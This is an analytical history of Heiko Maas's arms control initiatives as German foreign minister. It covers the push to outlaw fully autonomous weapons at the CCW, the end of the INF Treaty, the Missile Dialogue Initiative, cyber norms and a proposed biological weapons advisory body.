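# Heiko Maas as German Foreign Minister and the Push to Rethink Arms Control for New Technologies, 2018–2021

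## What Germany had already promised when Maas took office

Heiko Maas is a German politician of the Social Democratic Party (SPD), the centre-left party that governed as junior partner of Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats from 2013 to 2021. He was justice minister from December 2013 to March 2018 and foreign minister from 14 March 2018 to 8 December 2021. As foreign minister he argued, at the UN General Assembly in September 2018 and in many other places, for a ban on "killer robots" and for arms control that would also cover cyber operations, new missiles and biotechnology. Some of this was new, but much of it was already in documents that his party had signed before he took office.

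The Foreign Office leads on arms control and negotiates abroad, while the Defence Ministry decides what the armed forces, the Bundeswehr, want to buy, and parliament approves the money. The split between the ministries shows in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), which contains the government's reply to written questions on autonomous weapons from the Greens, then in opposition. The Foreign Office sent the reply on 2 July, less than four months into Maas's term. But on the legal reviews that every new weapon must pass under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol, the reply referred to a steering group inside the Defence Ministry. So a foreign minister could propose a rule in Geneva and still have little say over what it would mean for German equipment.

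### The weapons and the forum

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners and Maas call them "killer robots". Air defence already works this way, though only in simple and clearly structured surroundings, according to Dahlmann and Dickow's *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), a study for SWP, a Berlin institute that advises the German government.

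Patriot, an American-made missile system used by the Bundeswehr, is the obvious German example. An incoming missile leaves the crew very little time, so the system can detect an object, locate and track it, choose a response, fire and check the result on its own. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in den Streitkräften*, Sauer (2018), a political scientist at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, judges autonomy by whether a machine can perform the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets. By that test, Patriot has long been fully autonomous. Sauer did not want to ban it. He thought that shooting down a shell or a missile raises few legal or moral problems, but that problems arise when the same capability is used in mobile weapons that attack tanks, ships or infantry.

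In its July 2018 reply, the government defined autonomous weapons differently, counting only those "conceivable in the future" that would be wholly outside human control over life and death. It excluded systems with some autonomous functions, such as those for bomb disposal, mine clearance and protection. Under this definition, the government could tell the Deutscher Bundestag that the Bundeswehr had no autonomous or partly autonomous weapons, only systems that soldiers steer remotely or that follow pre-programmed algorithms. The government also had no research projects on lethal autonomous weapons and planned none. Asked whether France's announced spending of 100 million euros a year on artificial intelligence in weapons was consistent with its stance in Geneva, the government answered that opposing lethal autonomous weapons did not rule out research on AI for weapons with autonomous functions.

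Germany proposed to ban only this narrow category, the fully autonomous weapon. The ban would not have required the country to give up anything it owned or planned to build. It would also have left out much of what worried specialists at the time. Dahlmann and Dickow were concerned about assistance systems that filter data and prepare options until the human operator is approving choices he can no longer check. They also found that Germany had no working definition precise enough to explain its position in the negotiations, and they wanted the Defence Ministry, as the potential user of such weapons, to write one.

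Those negotiations take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which deals with weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It opened for signature on 10 April 1981 and came into force on 2 December 1983, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Member states add separate protocols to the convention, each on one type of weapon. Campaigners often cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before any army had used such a laser in war.

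The CCW decides by consensus, so any member state present can block a new protocol, or even a mandate to negotiate one. Frustrated states can negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But such a treaty does not bind the countries that stay out, and for autonomous weapons those would probably be the countries best able to build them.

### The coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018

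German governing parties set out their plans in a coalition agreement. The Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the SPD concluded one early on 27 November 2013, as *Coalition agreement reached* (2013) records. It committed them to work for the *völkerrechtliche Ächtung*, the outlawing under international law, of fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. The negotiators had this sentence in their draft shortly before the CCW states in Geneva decided to begin talks on the subject the next year. The defence blog Augen geradeaus! joked about the timing in *Anlauf für Verbot ‚von ‚Killer-Robotern‘ in der UN-Waffenkonvention* (2013). Maas joined the cabinet that took office on this programme.

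The same parties' next agreement, CDU, CSU and SPD's *Ein neuer Aufbruch für Europa* (2018), is dated 7 February 2018, five weeks before Maas became foreign minister. The official edition, the Bundesregierung's *Koalitionsvertrag* (2018), has two sentences on autonomous weapons. In them, the parties reject "autonomous weapon systems that are removed from human control" and add, "We want to outlaw [*ächten*] them worldwide."

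The German policy term *Ächtung* is ambiguous. In the Middle Ages it meant declaring a person an outlaw. In policy texts today it can mean either a treaty that prohibits a weapon or a joint condemnation with no legal force, whereas *Verbot* clearly means a legal ban. Sauer understood the coalition to be aiming at a ban, as did Dahlmann and Dickow. The government itself was less definite. When the Greens asked whether it supported the European Parliament's aim of prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, it did not say yes or no but referred them to its answers about *Ächtung*. They also asked whether it would push for a mandate to negotiate a prohibition treaty from 2019, and it referred them to a paragraph on the options that Germany and France had tabled. It did rule out a German law against such weapons, saying that international law already bound the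 country.

The 2018 agreement also changed the wording slightly, from *Ächtung* "under international law" in the 2013 text to *Ächtung* "worldwide". The change may be only stylistic, and the government went on describing its aim in much the same terms. But the 2018 wording, which Maas inherited, was looser.

In the same chapter, the parties also promised that Germany would take "new initiatives" for arms control and disarmament, so Maas would be carrying out his instructions if he launched one. They wanted to bring armed drones into arms control agreements, a promise already made in 2013. They also wanted to intensify the "Structured Dialogue", a series of security talks in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia and the United States.

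That dialogue grew out of an initiative by an earlier Social Democratic foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier. In 2016, after Russia had annexed Crimea and brought war to eastern Ukraine, Steinmeier called for a new start in conventional arms control in Europe, meaning limits and transparency for troops and for equipment such as tanks and aircraft. *German Leadership in Arms Control* (2019), a paper by Mölling and Schütz for the German Council on Foreign Relations with Foreign Office funding, compares his initiative with the one Maas began in 2018. Steinmeier's was mostly about conventional forces and Maas's about emerging technologies, but the paper says both men were reacting to a military crisis and wanted arms control to cover new kinds of weapons such as drones and hypersonic missiles. Mölling and Schütz doubted that either initiative would get far, partly because Moscow and Washington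 were reluctant and partly because German politicians still thought of arms control as counting and capping equipment.

### The Franco-German middle course

By the government's own account, the CCW's informal working group in Geneva came about in 2014 largely on German initiative. Germany coordinated one of the group's themes that year and chaired it in 2015 and 2016. It also paid for iPRAW, an SWP-led international panel of researchers that presented its findings alongside the official sessions. In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). France and Germany brought a joint working paper to the new group's first meeting in November 2017, when Maas's predecessor, Sigmar Gabriel, was foreign minister.

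The core of the paper was a political declaration, a joint statement that commits governments politically but does not bind them in law. The government described the plan to the Deutscher Bundestag as a sequence:

- The CCW states declare that people must keep effective control over all future lethal autonomous weapons.
- On that basis they agree on transparency measures, and they set up a committee of scientists within the CCW to keep them informed about the technology.
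- In a further step they adopt a code of conduct for armed forces.

None of this was a treaty. In July 2018 the government wrote that an international *Ächtung* (outlawing) did not look achievable for now because the member states were too far apart. It said the joint paper could serve as a bridge and keep the talks from stalling.

The states were far apart. *Crunch Time* (2018), a report by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, lists 26 states calling for one after the April 2018 session. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti were the latest to join. China's place on the list is doubtful because it spoke of banning the use of such weapons but not their development, and Sauer called its signals unclear. In August, Austria, Brazil and Chile went further and proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument to guarantee meaningful human control.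 The United States and Russia rejected any regulation, according to Sauer. Dahlmann and Dickow, who counted 28 states for a ban by early 2019, also list Israel and South Korea as opponents of a ban and describe Britain as against regulation. In their view, states that could build autonomous weapons and had shown an interest in doing so did not want a ban.

The 26 states calling for a ban were a minority of the CCW's roughly 125 members, but *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) reported from the November 2017 session that most states saw a legally binding instrument as the best option. Some of those states may have wanted binding rules on human control without an outright ban. Acheson was also writing for a disarmament group and probably meant most of the states that spoke. Even a majority could not decide anything in the CCW.

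Germany wanted *Ächtung* but had not joined the 26, which left it between the camps. One respectable reason was the consensus rule. A declaration would have given supporters of a treaty a written norm to build on without placing any legal duty on its opponents. Another reason was France. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, describes Germany as seeking a common position with Paris almost by habit, especially after Donald Trump's election, at a time when France was unwilling to support a full ban.

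Germany saw the declaration as a first step, but its partner France, as Dahlmann and Dickow observe, had shown no openness to binding rules at all. Sauer warned that a first step can be misused as the last one, leaving the talks well short of what the coalition agreement had promised. He wanted Germany to state its aim more clearly in 2019 and to press for a proper negotiating mandate. His objection seems right, because under consensus a state that disliked the later steps could sign the declaration and block everything after it, and nothing in the plan as the government described it would have prevented that.

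In July 2018 the government was still asking for a mandate to negotiate the declaration, and it described the contents only in outline, with no mention of a draft. In early 2019 Dahlmann and Dickow were still discussing what such a declaration "could" contain. It is unclear whether French and German diplomats had their own draft by then. The CCW states had agreed only on a list of "possible" guiding principles in August 2018, which Dahlmann and Dickow call a cautious and non-binding first attempt at agreement.

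### The INF Treaty

Maas also inherited a dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Germany was not a party to the treaty but had a great deal at stake, since missiles of that range in Europe would have been stationed on German soil or aimed at it. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, and Russia denied it. In the Bundesregierung's 2018 text, the coalition parties called for strict compliance, wrote of well-founded concerns about a Russian breach and warned that such weapons could reach any target in Europe. They made no provision for an American withdrawal.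 On 20 October 2018, seven months after Maas took office, President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

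## What Maas asked for in his speeches and articles

On 27 June 2018, four months before Trump's announcement, Maas gave a speech on arms control that did not mention killer robots or AI. He was speaking at the Tiergarten Conference of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD. The conference that year marked 50 years of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Speech by Heiko Maas* (2018), he names three tasks: defusing the crises over Iran and North Korea, getting Washington and Moscow talking again, and keeping alive the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. He came closest to his later theme when he complained that the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe took no account of technology from recent decades. He also wanted to use Germany's seat on the UN Security Council in 2019 and 2020 to work against the spread of "advanced weapon systems", but did not say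 which ones.

In the June speech, Maas also argued against the new treaty banning nuclear weapons, which many in the room probably favoured. He told them that it would not remove a single warhead, because the nuclear powers had stayed out, and that it might even weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This argument fits poorly with what he asked for later, because it also counts against a treaty on killer robots without the United States and Russia. He could have replied that states can agree more easily to forgo a weapon they do not yet have, but he did not say this in any of his texts from these months.

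Two days later he told the Bundestag what Germany planned to do on the Security Council. *Deutschland im Sicherheitsrat der Vereinten Nationen 2019* (Fitschen, 2019) reprints the speech. Maas spoke about small arms and praised the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, for putting disarmament back on the agenda, but he did not mention autonomous weapons.

His party's members of parliament were more outspoken. On 31 August 2018, as a round of the Geneva talks ended, Brunner and Hitschler (2018) set out the position of the SPD group in the Bundestag in *Autonome Waffensysteme international ächten*. The group categorically rejected developing, buying or using lethal autonomous weapons. It wanted the talks to aim clearly at a *verbindlicher Verbotsvertrag* (binding prohibition treaty) and called American and Russian obstruction irresponsible. The headline uses the verb *ächten* and the text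 uses *Verbot* (ban), so for these two Social Democrats *Ächtung* clearly meant a legal ban.

### Three sentences at the United Nations

Maas addressed the General Assembly four weeks later, on 28 September. His speech was mainly about what he called the crisis of multilateralism, a phrase UN News used in its headline, *'Crisis of multilateralism' makes world's ills appear 'irresolvable'*. He discussed Syria, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Ukraine, North Korea and Iran, then autonomous weapons, and later climate change, peacekeeping and human rights. The passage on autonomous weapons was three sentences long, about 60 words out of some 2,250 in the English text.

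In the English version of *Speech by Foreign Minister Maas at the general debate* (2018), Maas said that rules must keep pace with technology, or killer robots might soon move from science fiction to "deadly reality". He asked delegates to back "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons – before it is too late!", both at the General Assembly and in the Geneva talks.

The German text that Fitschen reprints is worded differently. In it, Maas asks for support for "unsere Initiative für eine Ächtung vollautonomer Waffen", using the word *Ächtung* rather than *Verbot*. The German initiative in Geneva at the time was the Franco-German plan for a non-binding political declaration. One could just about describe that as a step towards *Ächtung*, but it was not an initiative to ban anything. The German sentence was therefore defensible and the English one was misleading, though the translator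 may simply have picked the most natural English word.

Some German readers also rejected the looser meaning. In March 2019 the campaign group Facing Finance (2019) and eleven co-signatories quoted the *Ächtung* sentence back to Maas and told him that a declaration alone contradicted the coalition agreement.

In both versions, the request covers only weapons entirely outside human control, the narrow category the government had used in its July answer to the Greens. Maas therefore asked for no more than existing policy, and for less than the SPD parliamentary group had demanded in August. But he presented the request to a much larger audience and used the campaigners' term for the weapons, "killer robots".

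### How the INF crisis widened the demand

Maas did not immediately connect the INF crisis with new technology. Three days after Trump's announcement, an interviewer asked him what could replace the treaty. He replied, in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Preventing a new arms race* (2018), that the debates of the 1980s no longer fitted and that Europe needed a new common policy towards the East. He did not mention robots, cyber operations or hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight.

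Two weeks later he had a programme. In an article for Spiegel Online on 6 November, *We need to talk about disarmament* (2018), Maas argued that saving the INF Treaty would not be enough to keep Europe safe and that Germany "must rethink arms control and disarmament policy". He listed four areas:

1. Americans, Europeans and Russians should return to serious talks about the risks that new weapons and gaps in the existing agreements create for all of them.
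2. Germany would propose a comprehensive international system of transparency for missiles, including cruise missiles, with the Middle East and East Asia in view as well as Europe.
3. Maas would press China for transparency and arms control on his visit to Beijing in the following days. He thought the Americans were right to complain that China was arming on a massive scale without any confidence-building measures.
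4. The rules should keep up with new weapons. Germany would host an international conference in Berlin in 2019 to look for ways of controlling them.

Maas had already called in June for talks with Moscow and Washington. The second and third points addressed gaps in the INF Treaty, which bound only the United States and Russia. The fourth repeated the request about killer robots from his UN speech six weeks earlier, including the phrases "science fiction" and "deadly reality". He now made it part of a response to a missile crisis, and listed space weapons and hypersonic missiles first, with killer robots as a further example. He wrote that Germany already had an initiative on killer robots and wanted "to go even further".

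He repeated the four points in the Bundestag on 8 November, in *Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas* (2018). As a reason for treating the new weapons together, he said that the question of human control also arises with hypersonic and space weapons. He promised to raise the subject in the Security Council as well as at the Berlin conference. In the English version he says that lethal autonomous weapons "need to be prohibited worldwide", the firmest wording in any of these texts. But given how *Ächtung* was translated in September, the English alone does not show that he was now demanding a legal ban.

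Maas's programme was in the news again in December, when DW, the German international broadcaster, reported on his interview with the *Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung*. DW said he had announced a German-led initiative on global disarmament, but that concrete details remained unknown. The quotations mostly repeated what he had said in November. He said that rules were lagging behind technology, and he spoke of weapons that kill independently of human control and of missiles and space weapons that only sounded like science fiction. He also said that gaps in the current rules allowed China to build up its arms without oversight.

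In January 2019, Maas began to use grander language. He told *Der Spiegel*, in an interview titled *Strengthening the European pillar of the transatlantic alliance* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2019), that he wanted to use Germany's Security Council seat to launch "a new international arms control architecture". All states with a nuclear deterrent would have to take part in the talks. His interviewers called this wishful thinking, since neither China nor the United States had shown any interest. Maas replied that Germany would work persistently to get the issue on the agenda, which was a much smaller aim but one that a country of Germany's size could hope to achieve.

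In an interview with the *Berliner Morgenpost* published on 2 February, he added cyber weapons to the list. The English text, the German Federal Foreign Office's *Arms control is pure realpolitik* (2019), gives his examples as "autonomous weapons, cyber weapons, killer robots", although killer robots are autonomous weapons. He said hardly any international rules covered them yet. That was too strong, at least for autonomous weapons. No rule had been written specifically for them, but the government had told the Greens in July 2018 that international law already bound Germany.

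The last text before the conference was an English-language article of 15 February for the *Security Times*, a newspaper produced for the Munich Security Conference. In *Slaying the dragon* (2019), Maas begins with a sculpture outside the UN headquarters in New York, a Saint George killing a dragon made from pieces of Soviet SS-20 and American Pershing missiles. He then puts a question about each of four technologies:

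- How can states keep 5G mobile networks from being misused for cyber warfare?
- How can they stop terrorists, criminals or other states from turning biotechnology into weapons?
- How can they prevent autonomous weapons from using the AI developed for civilian drones to select and attack targets without human involvement?
- How should they deal with hypersonic missiles that leave only seconds to react?

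Maas had added biotechnology to the list and dropped space weapons. He wrote that all four questions were still unanswered and proposed an international dialogue on them that would include China, India, Japan and the companies developing the technology. The article does not use the word "ban", even for autonomous weapons, perhaps because he wanted to avoid putting off guests whose governments opposed one. The omission also fits the way the programme had grown, because a ban makes little sense for 5G or biotechnology, where the same techniques serve civilian and military purposes.

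### The case for acting early

Maas never made the whole argument in one place, but one can put it together from these texts. States negotiate about the weapons they know, and their agreements become outdated as weapons change. His example was the missiles Russia had stationed in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. Their range was too short to fall under the INF Treaty, yet they could reach large parts of the EU within minutes. If rules always lag behind weapons in this way, the best time to agree on a rule is before armies have bought the weapon and built their plans around it. Maas said only "before it is too late", but this is the best reason for regulating a weapon that, by the German definition, did not yet exist.

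Maas wrote that hypersonic missiles would cut reaction times "to just a few seconds, thus eroding the ability for human control". He did not spell out how this could lead to war, but a government that has only seconds to respond to an attack will be tempted to leave the response to a machine. Its rivals will then have the same reason to do so, and a false alarm could start a war before anyone has checked it.

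"A few seconds" looks exaggerated as a general figure. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres per second, so it needs roughly five minutes to fly 500 kilometres. Defenders would have less time than that, because they may detect a low-flying missile late and would not know at once where it was heading. But for most targets they would still have minutes, and older ballistic missiles already leave them only minutes. The argument still holds, but the problem it describes is less new.

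The argument would also justify wider limits than Maas asked for. If the danger is that people lose the time to judge, it extends to the assistance systems that worried Dahlmann and Dickow, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover.

Maas also argued that arms control was in Germany's interest. When the *Berliner Morgenpost* asked whether his hope for a world without nuclear weapons was naive, he replied that arms control was "pure realpolitik", a phrase the paper used as its headline. Germany had no nuclear weapons and would be within range of any new missiles in Europe, so it had much to gain from limits that applied to everyone. In the *Security Times* he wrote that lasting security needs military strength as well as cooperation, and in the *Morgenpost* interview he stood by the plan to raise defence spending to 1.5 per cent of GDP by 2024.

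This is convincing for Germany but less so for the United States, Russia or China, because a country that expects to lead in a technology gives up more by accepting limits on it. Maas answered by citing the INF Treaty to the Bundestag as proof that both sides are safer once they overcome their distrust. But unlike the software in an autonomous weapon, the missiles each side held in 1987 were ones the other wanted gone, and inspectors could count them as they were destroyed.

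### The objection from the German Council on Foreign Relations

In June 2019, Mölling and Schütz doubted that the Maas initiative would make headway, and they thought German politicians' rhetoric was part of the problem. In their view, talk of disarmament and a new Cold War led Germans to expect too much of arms control. Germans tended to equate it with getting rid of weapons, when its purpose was to lower the risk of war by making military plans more transparent and limiting the most destabilising options. They added that the German debate discouraged the EU and NATO partners Berlin would need for any new agreement.

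This criticism fits Maas only in part. He used the word "disarmament" freely, and he meant phrases like "killer robots" and "deadly reality" to alarm. But he also said repeatedly that the Cold War was over. In the Spiegel Online article he rejected the comparison with the 1980s and warned that quick results were not guaranteed. He proposed transparency for missiles but no numerical limits. The criticism is stronger on the question of partners. Maas wrote that Europeans would need a common position, but he had announced the programme first and promised to bring them on board in the following months.

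Mölling and Schütz's more fundamental objection is military. The old treaty on conventional forces limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. They argue that a modern force fights as a network in which any sensor can pass information through a command post to any weapon, and that the network matters more than any single weapon in it. For example, an air operation needs tanker aircraft and electronic jamming as much as fighters, and several allies may supply the different parts. A limit on one type of weapon is therefore a poor guide to what the whole force can do. They wanted Germany to monitor military capabilities continuously, agree its approach with allies before approaching Russia, and support deterrence as much as arms control.

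Maas listed types of weapons and technologies, so the objection applies to his lists. It is a particular problem for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In a network, one computer may find the target, another may recommend the strike, and a soldier elsewhere may press the button, so no single piece of equipment would be a fully autonomous weapon. A rule about how people decide to attack would deal with this better than a rule about a category of weapon. Maas's concern with human control was a step toward such a rule, but he did not propose one in these texts.

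The paper states that its opinions are the authors' own, and the Foreign Office's funding does not seem to have softened the criticism. The ministry may have welcomed the proposed remedy more than the criticism, because Mölling and Schütz still wanted Germany to lead on arms control, but with more modest expectations.

### The later General Assembly speeches

Maas did not repeat his request at the General Assembly in either of the next two years. In *Speech by Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the General Debate* (2019), given on 25 September, the passage on arms control is about nuclear weapons. He called on the remaining states to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty, and he was proud that Germany had brought nuclear arms control back to the Security Council that April, for the first time in seven years. He had promised to raise new weapons in the Council, but the success he reported there was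 on nuclear arms. He mentioned cyber technology once, in a list of topics for a meeting of like-minded foreign ministers.

A year later, in his video address *Speech Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the 75th General Assembly* (2020), Maas again called for nuclear disarmament and defended the nuclear agreement with Iran. He did not mention autonomous weapons, AI or cyber operations.

He still raised the subject at times. In November 2019 he said, "Killer robots must never become a reality," in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019). In April 2020 he opened an online meeting on autonomous weapons with *Video message by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas to the Berlin Forum* (2020). By then he was mostly addressing people who already worked on the issue.

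## The Berlin conferences and the plans for missiles, cyber and biotechnology

The conference Maas had announced, "Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control", took place at the Foreign Office in Berlin on 15 March 2019. According to Stephanie Liechtenstein's *Regulating new military technologies* (2019), 450 diplomats and experts attended. The foreign ministers of Sweden and the Netherlands, Margot Wallström and Stef Blok, came to support Maas, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also spoke. In *Countering Challenges Affecting Disarmament, Arms Control and Non-Proliferation* (Nakamitsu, 2019), she describes "a growing sense of unease" about new technologies and wants governments to address them at the highest level.

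Maas began *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas* (2019) with the German chemist Fritz Haber, whose work on ammonia led to artificial fertiliser and saved countless people from starvation. Haber also helped the German army use chlorine and phosgene in the First World War, apparently hoping that gas would shorten the war. Maas concluded that rules almost always come too late, because the world banned poison gas only in 1925, after it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers. But he did not want to hold technology back, which he said would be "fatal" for a high-tech exporting country like Germany.

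A rule against gas weapons existed before the First World War, but it was too narrow. At The Hague in 1899, states including Germany promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 German troops instead released chlorine from cylinders on the ground. This is an awkward precedent for the similarly narrow ban Germany wanted on autonomous weapons.

Maas then made four proposals. He wanted states to establish the principle of effective human control over all lethal weapons, as a step towards banning fully autonomous ones. He also wanted an international expert dialogue on missiles. He called for common standards of behaviour in cyber operations, beginning with attacks that no country could want, such as those on banks, world trade and aviation. Finally, he promised that Germany would work for a permanent body of experts to advise the members of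 the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned biological weapons since 1975.

Only the missile dialogue and the advisory body were new. The first proposal repeated the Franco-German plan, and the CCW states adopted non-binding guiding principles that November. On cyber operations, Maas said that the UN and the OSCE already had the necessary processes and that only the political will was missing.

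### The three-minister declaration and the money for research

Maas, Wallström and Blok issued a joint political declaration at the conference, which *Germany Backs UN Chief in Countering Autonomous Weapons* (Jaura, 2019) quotes at length. The three ministers promised to work together to strengthen existing arms control for biological, chemical, conventional and nuclear weapons, and urged Russia to comply with the INF Treaty again before August. They wanted to analyse the possible effects of new technologies and "identify the need for further regulation". They called for a shared understanding of how technology may change war, more cooperation against the uncontrolled spread of weapons, and talks with scientists and industry about ethical standards.

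These are mostly commitments to study and talk. None of the points Jaura quotes calls for a ban on killer robots or sets the three governments a deadline for new rules. The short list of signatories also shows how far Maas was from the "new international arms control architecture" he had described in January. It included no nuclear power, not even France, Germany's partner in Geneva.

Two months later, on 21 May 2019, Maas gave a speech at Hamburg's City Hall to honour the IFSH, the peace research institute at the city's university. He announced up to one million euros from the Foreign Office budget "this year and in the following years" for an IFSH project on arms control and emerging technologies. IFSH's *Review Report Ruestungskontrolle Neue Technologien*, which covers the work up to April 2021, calls it the largest arms control research project ever funded in Germany. The project was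 due to run until the end of 2022. The institute also opened an office in Berlin to stay in closer contact with the government, and IFSH's *Jahresbericht 2024* notes that the office marked its fifth anniversary in September 2024.

Maas presented the grant as fulfilling a promise in the 2018 coalition agreement to strengthen academic expertise in peace and conflict research. He described the promise in general terms, so the focus on new technologies seems to have come later. In the same speech he took credit for a "group of friends" of 24 states that discussed conventional arms control and for the Structured Dialogue in the OSCE, both of which began under Steinmeier. He also said that a second conference in 2020 would examine what progress Germany had made and where it had to try harder.

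### Missiles

The Missile Dialogue Initiative first met in Berlin on 17 and 18 October 2019, according to *Missiles and stability in Europe*, a talk Podvig (2019) gave there. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, ran the initiative with support from the German Foreign Office. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), which sent two fellows, described it as a three-year project to build a network of analysts and policymakers, produce research on missile technology and work towards recommendations to governments. Wolfgang Ischinger, who then chaired the Munich Security Conference, joined the initiative's advisory board, according to the European Leadership Network's *ELN at the Missile Dialogue Initiative* (2019).

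In his opening speech, Maas welcomed Chinese, Russian, Indian, Pakistani, American, European and Middle Eastern perspectives. He had brought together people from most of the important missile powers, which few governments were managing in the year the INF Treaty ended. But these were experts, and their statements did not bind their governments. Maas hoped the initiative would become a "clearing house" for ideas and might one day contribute to "an arms control regime for the 21st century". He also promised that the meetings would not be held behind closed doors. That suited his call for transparency, though people who know about secret missile programmes tend to speak less freely in public.

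Maas usually explained the danger of hypersonic missiles by their speed. Sauer argues in *Konventionelle Rüstungskontrolle und neue Technologien* (2020), a study for the Metis institute at his university, that the new problem with hypersonic gliders is uncertainty, not speed. Because a glider can manoeuvre, the defender does not know for some time where it is going. Nor can the defender tell whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional, since countries have not settled on either. A government that fears a nuclear attack has a much stronger reason to strike back at once, before it loses its own weapons.

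If Sauer is right, some useful measures would be fairly simple. States could announce tests in advance, exchange flight data from them or declare which type of warhead their gliders carry. He also suggests a moratorium on testing, which he calls ambitious but easy to verify. An expert forum could have prepared such measures, but they would still have needed government support.

In its disarmament report for 2020, the Bundesregierung (2021) says that the initiative had become a global network and calls it an urgently needed forum. The government was judging its own project, and the report describes discussions but no decisions. It is hard to connect any government's later choices about missiles with the initiative. Its research may have influenced officials without leaving a trace, but any effect on the missiles themselves must have been small. *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (Friedensgutachten,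 2026), from the German peace research institutes' yearly report, describes how Russia has expanded its ground-launched missiles since the INF Treaty ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The institutes now want Germany to seek a moratorium on stationing new ground-launched missiles in the old INF range, with transparency on both sides.

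One of Maas's aims in November 2018, a worldwide system of transparency for missiles, survives in a modest form. In August 2026, 41 governments, including Germany and the United States but not China or Russia, made a statement in Geneva on announcing ballistic missile launches (Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). The expert forum was new under Maas, but the practice of announcing launches was not, because members of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002, were already expected to do so.

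### Cyber operations

In his March 2019 speech, Maas asked what disarmament could mean when the weapon is code that anyone can copy and send around the world. Sauer's study deals with the same difficulty in software-driven weapons, such as drones that may be able to swarm autonomously. For such cases, Metis recommends agreeing first on how states may use a technology and addressing the hardware later. Maas's "behavioural norms" for cyberspace fit this approach well.

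But many of these norms already existed. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN on eleven voluntary norms, one of which is that states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure. Later that year, the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. The OSCE adopted its own confidence-building measures in 2013 and 2016, and Liechtenstein calls it the only international organisation to have agreed on politically binding measures of this kind. The larger problem was that states ignored their promises, and Maas came closer to identifying it when he complained about political will than when he called for new norms.

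In September 2020, Metis described the UN expert talks on cyberspace as stalled. They recovered in 2021, when two UN groups agreed on reports that largely confirmed the norms of 2015. In July 2025, the UN's members agreed to set up a permanent forum on the subject.

The EU took a firmer step on 17 May 2019, two months after the Berlin conference, when its member states created a legal basis for freezing the assets of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks and banning those people from entering the EU. European leaders had already called for work on such sanctions in October 2018, and Britain and the Netherlands were among the main promoters.

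The EU first used these powers on 30 July 2020, a month into Germany's presidency of the EU Council. It sanctioned six people and three organisations from Russia, China and North Korea over cyberattacks that included WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks of malicious software that disabled computers around the world in 2017, and an attempt to break into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

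In May 2020 the Foreign Office summoned the Russian ambassador over the 2015 hack of the Bundestag and announced that it would seek EU sanctions against those responsible. In October the EU sanctioned two Russian military intelligence officers and one of the service's units for the attack. Maas's ministry thus helped put the sanctions to use, though they were a means of punishing attackers and did not limit what any state could develop.

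### Biotechnology

Maas's most specific promise was an advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention. As of 7 December 2026, that body does not exist.

Maas argued, correctly, that nobody could have foreseen today's biotechnology when the convention came into force in 1975, but the ban is not outdated. The Friedensgutachten explains that the convention defines a biological weapon by its purpose and forbids any agent, material or equipment that has no protective or other peaceful justification. The ban therefore already covers a new pathogen designed with AI if it is meant as a weapon. The convention's members lack a reliable way to find out what has become possible and a way to check whether others comply.

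An advisory body would help with the first problem. Liechtenstein describes a SIPRI report for the 2019 conference that gives examples of what the body would have to watch. Laboratory robots could speed up the cycle of designing, building and testing a biological weapon, and AI could help find ways to make an agent more contagious or more harmful. The same tools are useful in medicine, so judging how worrying a development is would often require scientists.

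Germany has continued to push for a scientific and technological advisory body through two changes of chancellor. In its arms control report for 2025, the Bundesregierung (2026) says it still supports the body and traces the idea to a German proposal of 2019. The body would assess developments in fields such as biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and recommend action to the member states. Of the four proposals, this one links Maas's speech most clearly to current German policy. However, Russia had already proposed a scientific advisory committee for the convention in 2016.

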